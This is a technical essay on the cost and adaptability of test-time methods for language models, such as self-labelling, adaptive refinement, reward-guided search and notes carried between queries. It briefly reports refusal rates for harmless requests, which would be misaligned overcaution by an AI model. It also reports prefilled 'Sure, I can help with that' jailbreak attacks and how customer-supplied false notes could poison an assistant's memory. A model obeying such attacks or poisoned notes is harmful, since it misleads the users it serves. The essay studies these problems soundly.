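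For methods that label a whole pool of examples, most of the cost comes before the first query. To score a set of n labels, ICM runs the model once for each example, and it does this again every time it considers another label. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that it needs at least about n/2 runs per example, so the total grows with n²:

| Examples | Minimum runs of the model, about n²/2 |
|---|---|
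| 256 | 33,000 |
| 1,000 | 500,000 |
| 30,000 | 450 million |

Labelling 256 examples took hours with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on four H200 GPUs. Labelling 1,000 would take about 15 times as long, even before counting the longer prompts. For the simple bootstrap, the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of examples. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32.

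Labels in the prompt also add computation to each query. If 160 examples contain 100 tokens each, the model processes 16,000 extra tokens, which takes about 2.2 PFLOPs for a 70-billion-parameter model. A server can avoid most of this computation by storing and reusing the result for the examples, if they stay the same and come first in the prompt. Fine-tuning on the labels removes the extra tokens.

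### Refining only the doubtful queries

Most services receive many easy queries, and refining those answers wastes computation. A program can give every query a cheap first answer and refine only the doubtful ones. If the first answer costs c₀, the check for doubt costs s, and refinement costs c for a share p of the queries, then

average cost per query = c₀ + s + p × c

If Li and colleagues refined only 10% of queries and the check required no computation, refinement would use an average of 0.93 PFLOPs per query instead of 9.3. The break-even point would rise from about 7,800 queries to 78,000. A service would take almost nine months to reach it at 300 queries a day, but still under two hours at a million a day.

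Disagreement among a few answers to the same question is one sign of uncertainty that needs no labels. Suppose a program draws three answers, stops if they all agree, and otherwise draws 12 more and takes the majority answer from all 15. Each question has two possible answers. The model is right 95% of the time on easy questions, which make up 80% of the total, and 60% of the time on hard ones.

| | Average answers drawn | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard | Accuracy, all |
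|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 15 answers | 15 | 100% | 78.7% | 95.7% |
| Stop early if three agree | 6.1 | 100% | 77.1% | 95.4% |

Stopping early reduces computation by 59% and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. The loss comes from hard questions on which the first three answers are all wrong. It would be larger if the model often gave the same wrong answer with confidence, because the program would then stop on questions that need more computation.

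Other measures of uncertainty can require labels. Zhang's gates, for example, were trained on gold labels. Zhuang and colleagues suggest using their trained model for the first answer and searching further only when the answer's "energy" score is high, but the model that gives this score also needed labels. On kinds of tasks it had not been trained on, it ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It would therefore trigger unnecessary searches for some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

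A trained model that answers in one pass uses more computation on hard queries only when its answers are longer. With adaptive refinement, a developer can change the level of doubt that triggers refinement at any time, for instance to refine fewer answers when the service is busy. Users with the hardest questions wait longer, because the system has to produce a first answer, check it and refine it.

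## Adapting when prompts, facts or preferences change

Training fits a model to the conditions of one period. A later change in those conditions is called a distribution shift. Li and colleagues write that the need for retraining can stop models from adapting quickly, and they propose test-time preference optimization as an alternative. Whether test-time methods adapt faster depends on what has changed.

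### One assistant, three changes

Suppose an online shop runs a customer assistant, which it trained with RLHF on English questions about orders and returns. The weights have absorbed the shop's rule that customers can return goods within 30 days. Then three things change:

- New kinds of prompt: the shop opens in Portugal, and customers start writing in Portuguese. The right answers are the same, but neither the assistant nor its reward model has seen many such messages.
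- New facts: the return period drops to 14 days. Customers ask the same questions, but the old answer is now wrong.
- New preferences: customers who liked long, friendly replies now want two sentences. The old answers are still true, but they are no longer the best ones.

The table shows what each method would need.

| Method | Questions in Portuguese | 14-day rule | Short replies |
|---|---|---|---|
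| Voting or self-critique alone | Nothing, if the model already knows Portuguese | Can't adapt | Can't adapt |
| Editing the prompt | Perhaps an instruction about language | One sentence | One sentence |
| Examples the model labels itself | A batch of unlabelled messages | Can't adapt | Can't adapt |
| Search guided by a reward model | A reward model that is reliable in Portuguese | The rule, in the prompt or the reward model | A reward model that favours short replies |
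| Notes carried between queries | Feedback on earlier answers | Feedback that reveals the rule | Feedback that reveals the preference |
| RLHF | New prompts, probably new comparisons, and retraining | Comparisons that favour the new rule, and retraining | New comparisons and retraining |

Some changes are also easier for the shop to detect than others. It can learn the new return period from a single announcement. It can tell from a batch of messages that customers are writing in Portuguese, but not whether the assistant answers them well. It can detect a change in preferences only from what many customers say or choose.

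### When test-time methods adapt faster

Test-time methods can adapt to a change sooner than methods that retrain the model, because retraining takes time. They can do so only if something in the prompt or the score reflects the change.

Suppose the assistant still gives the old rule, "30 days", in 98% of its answers and the new rule, "14 days", in 2%. A majority vote among five answers will give the new rule less than once in 10,000 queries. Self-critique has the same problem, since the model would check its draft against the old rule in its weights and might "correct" 14 to 30.

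Now suppose the shop adds a sentence about the new rule to the prompt, and 80% of single answers follow it. A vote among five raises this to 94%. Most of the improvement still comes from the added sentence, which would have the same effect on an RLHF-trained model that answers only once. Adapting is fast because developers can edit the prompt, with or without test-time refinement. Retraining on the new rule would be slower, and the model might still accept the old rule, as the models of Davidson and colleagues did with changed facts.

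The shop can also handle the new preference with an instruction, because "reply in two sentences" is easy to write down. If customers can recognise a better reply but can't describe it, the shop needs new comparisons. Suppose it takes six weeks to collect them, a day to fit a reward model, and three more days to retrain and test the assistant. RLHF then takes 46 days, and test-time search with the new reward model takes 43, only about 7% less.

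Test-time search is much faster when a suitable reward model already exists. Li and colleagues guided the same fixed 70-billion-parameter model with two different reward models, so a developer can evidently replace the reward model without changing the main model's weights. But both reward models were general-purpose, and the experiment did not include a change in preferences.

Fresh unlabelled examples can also help with new kinds of prompt. The assistant could label a batch of Portuguese messages by topic and use them as examples the same day, though self-labelled examples work poorly for some groups. Another option is to update the weights on unlabelled queries, as Moradi and colleagues did with a verifier, but that is a form of retraining.

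### Reward models on unfamiliar text

Keeping the old reward model works only if its scores stay reliable on the new prompts and answers. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which a reward model picked the preferred answer 72.3% of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Accuracy fell to 70.3% when researchers translated the prompts into other languages, and to 65.7% when they replaced some words in the answers with random ones. Guessing would score 50%, so translation reduced the model's advantage over guessing by about 9%, and random words reduced it by about 30%. The 30% figure may overstate the model's weakness, because random words can make a good answer worse.

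*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which counts only rewordings that change neither an answer's content nor people's preference. Even these rewordings can reverse a reward model's choice. A shop that switches to short replies could have this problem, because the same advice would be phrased in ways that were rare in the reward model's training data.

The type of reward model matters too. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary reward models, which they call explicit, with the implicit ones that DPO uses. They trained both types on the same preferences, starting from the same six language models. The implicit ones were less accurate when the answers were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues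 explain that implicit rewards depend more on the exact tokens, so raising the reward of one answer can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

### Preference-trained models on new kinds of prompt

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how trained models perform when the prompts change. In one experiment, they trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on human preferences about summaries of Reddit posts, then had it summarise news articles. They measured how often GPT-5-nano judged the model's summary better than a human-written one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains a model on answers marked good or bad.

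| Training | Win rate, Reddit posts | Win rate, news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| KTO on Reddit preferences | 81.1% | 51.1% | 30.0 |
| GRPO on Reddit preferences | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| KTO on AI-made preferences, news | 95.4% | 83.0% | 12.4 |

The base model already had almost all of KTO's 30-point gap between Reddit posts and news, so the gap is weak evidence of a failure to generalise. Training on Reddit preferences more than tripled the win rate on news, so much of what the model learned carried over. GRPO gained less than KTO on Reddit posts and more on news. A gap can also reflect how hard the new prompts are. In another experiment, the base model did better on the new cooking questions (61.4%) than on the engineering questions that supplied the training data (54.6%).

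The method in the last row required retraining but no human preferences about news summaries. A larger model summarized each article, and training treated that summary as better than the dataset's original one. This raised the win rate on news to 83.0%, but the test compared the model's summaries with human-written reference summaries, the same kind of text it had been trained to beat. Karouzos and colleagues also found that this training made the model's answers much less varied.

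### Steering a fixed model with a reward model

Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, start from the claim that models need to adapt at test time to stay reliable as conditions drift. Their method, GGRO, intervenes where the model is uncertain:

1. The model writes until the entropy of its next-token probabilities passes a threshold. The text up to that point is one segment.
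2. The program calculates the gradient of the reward model's score, which estimates how changing a token would affect the score. It uses the gradient to choose a new first token for the segment.
3. The model rewrites the segment from this "nudging token". Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are up to eight versions.
4. The program keeps the version with the highest reward, and the model continues from there.

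Unlike best-of-N, GGRO can start the model on a passage it would rarely have produced. The table shows percentages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the attacks, the model's reply to each harmful request already begins with "Sure, I can help with that". MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice tests.

| Measure | No refinement | Best-of-64 | GGRO without gradients | GGRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
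| Successful attacks | 54.0 | 34.3 | 38.0 | 26.2 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6.0 | 0.4 | – | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 44.1 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 54.0 |
| ARC-Challenge accuracy | 84.0 | 92.8 | 93.0 | 94.3 |

The gradients mattered most against attacks. On MMLU-Pro, choosing among ordinary versions of each segment accounted for 8.8 of the 9.9 points gained. GGRO refused more harmless requests, such as a question about Minnie Mouse's home address, than best-of-64 did. With a 3-billion-parameter model and a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced successful attacks only from 67.8% to 59.4%.

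Lin and Zhang also observed over-optimisation directly. As best-of-N drew more samples on MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. GGRO's accuracy rose throughout, but they tested it with at most eight versions per segment.

These experiments show that a fixed model can handle one unusual kind of prompt better, but they do not test changes over time. GGRO probably would not adapt to the shop's new return period. If the assistant assigns nearly all the probability to "30 days", entropy is low at that point, so GGRO would not intervene. Even if it did, the reward model would have to score the new rule higher.

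*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests a shift in prompts more directly. It trains a guide for generation on Reddit-style questions and applies it to two other sets of prompts, one of them malicious. The guide earned higher rewards than competing methods on both sets, but those rewards came from a reward model that may itself be less reliable on unfamiliar prompts.

### Telling a new preference from noise

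A system that adapts quickly can also respond to an apparent change that isn't real. Lambert notes that people's preferences drift constantly, and that even the way choices appear on a screen influences them.

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured how stable moral preferences are. In three to five sessions over up to two weeks, they asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved many tradeoffs. For people whose answers were unstable, models fitted to their earlier answers became less accurate over time.

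Some people's choices seem to have changed because they moved to a simpler rule that used fewer of the patients' characteristics, and others' because they answered partly at random. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow a considered change of mind but ignore changes caused by tiredness or inattention, and that we can't tell from the choices alone which occurred. Preferences about a shop's replies may be more or less stable than moral judgments about who should get a kidney.

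Noise limits how fast any method can safely adapt. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that a customer's taste has changed. Customers with the old taste choose the shorter of two replies 20% of the time, and customers with the new taste choose it 80% of the time. After the customer chooses the shorter reply once, the probability that their taste has changed is only 31%. It rises to 64% after a second time and 88% after a third. This delay is the same whether the shop plans to edit a prompt or retrain a model.

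*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) criticises RLHF for relying on immediate judgments, because people may evaluate an answer differently after acting on it. For example, a customer may like a confident repair tip and find a week later that it didn't work. A test-time search that uses a reward model trained on such first reactions would make the same mistake.

If preferences have changed, old comparisons can mislead training. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) adapts DPO to give older comparisons exponentially less weight. If γ is a number below 1, a comparison made k steps ago has the weight

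weight = γᵏ

In simulated data with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps, this method outperformed standard DPO after preferences shifted. With a smaller γ, the method adapts faster but uses less data. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from ten steps ago keeps 60% of its weight, and all past comparisons together count as at most 400 full-weight ones. At γ = 0.8, the figures are 11% and 100, so random choices have more influence.

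*Controllable AI* (2026) notes that this weighting has a theoretical limit on how far the result can fall short of the best policy. It also notes that RLHF's KL penalty restricts how much the model changes but does not correct an outdated reward.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes putting examples of the new preferences in a reward model's prompt instead of retraining it. The paper finds that choices between two answers are not enough to identify the new reward, but that adding the time people took to choose makes it identifiable in theory. The shop would therefore need to collect new choices and record how long each one took.

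### Notes carried from one query to the next

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) have a fixed model maintain a set of notes, M, from one query to the next. For query number i, the model writes the answer yᵢ with the notes in its prompt and then updates them:

yᵢ = answer(xᵢ, Mᵢ), then Mᵢ₊₁ = update(Mᵢ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

The method uses no labels. The model evaluates whether its own answer was good enough to learn from, sometimes using a Python interpreter. One version also retrieves similar earlier questions and the model's answers to them.

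In the Game of 24, the player must combine four numbers to make 24. GPT-4o discovered early on that a short program could try all the combinations, and it saved the program in its notes. Its success rate was 99%, compared with 10% under ordinary prompting and 19% with the same instructions but no notes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept doing the arithmetic without a program and improved only from 12% to 14%.

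On AIME 2024, Claude's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0% with the notes and new instructions, and to 36.7% with the new instructions alone. The notes therefore account for about half of the gain, or four of the 30 problems. Taking a majority vote among three answers left accuracy at 23.3%. One version of the method lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on engineering questions from 53.2% to 44.0%. Suzgun and colleagues found that the method works best when the questions resemble one another, but that the model can then apply a faulty rule from the notes to similar questions. Smaller models gained less because they wrote fewer correct solutions to save.

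Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe another danger, which they call context collapse. In one run of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the model's notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model rewrote the notes in just 122 tokens, and its accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had reached without notes.

The paper's own method, ACE, divides the notes into separate items, each with counts of how often it helped or misled the model. One prompt has the model attempt a task, a second has it extract lessons from the result, and a third has it turn these into new items. An ordinary program then adds the items without rewriting the rest. In the table, AppWorld consists of tasks in simulated apps, FiNER of choosing the correct one of 139 labels for items in financial documents, and Formula of financial calculations. DeepSeek-V3.1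 answered the queries one after another. The figures are percentages.

| Benchmark | No notes | Dynamic Cheatsheet, no labels | ACE, no labels | ACE with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 42.4 | 51.9 | 59.5 | – |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 68.3 | 67.3 | 76.7 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 62.5 | 78.5 | 76.5 |

On AppWorld, both methods could learn from whether the model's code ran successfully. ACE scored 59.5% with a first phase of note-taking on training tasks and 56.1% without it. FiNER provides no such feedback, and both methods lowered accuracy there unless they had the correct answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses to misleading signals getting into the notes. Correct answers are not always necessary, since ACE did slightly better without them on Formula.

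*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* creates its notes before testing, and its main version uses labels. Learning from 100 mathematics problems with known answers cost about $18 and raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024 and from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025. Without the answers, the scores were 80.7% and 68.9%, so most of the gain depended on the labels. Notes that the model wrote without first attempting the problems did not help.

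The same paper argues that notes preserve a model's other abilities better than training does. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for mathematics scored 18.3% on web searches, compared with 31.9% for the model it started from. DeepSeek did well in both areas by switching between two sets of notes. But DeepSeek is a much larger model and scored 63.2% on web searches even without notes, so only the trained model's decline is good evidence for the argument.

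The shop's assistant could learn the new return period this way if refused refunds produced a reliable signal. Learning it from customers' messages alone would be risky. If one customer insists that the limit is 60 days and the assistant saves this as a note, it will give later customers the wrong answer. If the shop gets 300 queries a day and 5% are about returns, a wrong note that goes unnoticed for ten days would affect 150 answers.

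### Speed, consistency and auditing

An edit to the prompt takes effect with the next query and lasts only while the text stays in the prompt. Retraining takes longer, but afterward the prompt no longer needs the instruction. Long notes in a prompt can cost less than their length suggests, because input tokens the server has already stored are cheaper. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, the server had already stored 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the price of input by 82.6%.

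Fast adaptation can make answers less consistent. If each customer has separate notes, two people who ask about the same return may get different answers. Separate notes suit preferences such as reply length, but the return period should be the same for everyone. Shared notes that change after every query also create differences, because each answer depends on the queries that came before it. A busy service may answer thousands of queries at once, each with a slightly different version of the notes. The shop could avoid this by updating the notes once a day, but it would then adapt to changes more slowly.

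Notes also help with auditing. A dated log would let the shop check which return rule was in the prompt when a customer complained. Zhang and colleagues point out that privacy law may require some items to be deleted. Inspecting the notes still takes work, since 18,000 tokens is roughly 14,000 words, and deleting an item does not remove other items the model derived from it. Reading the notes also doesn't reveal whether the model followed them. In the earlier example, the model ignored the new rule in one answer in five, even though the rule was in the prompt.

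Quick edits can also bypass the checks that a new model goes through before release. The shop could keep a fixed set of test questions and run them whenever the prompt or notes change. It could then put urgent changes in the prompt and add lasting ones to the weights at the next scheduled training run. A return period that changes every season should stay in the prompt.
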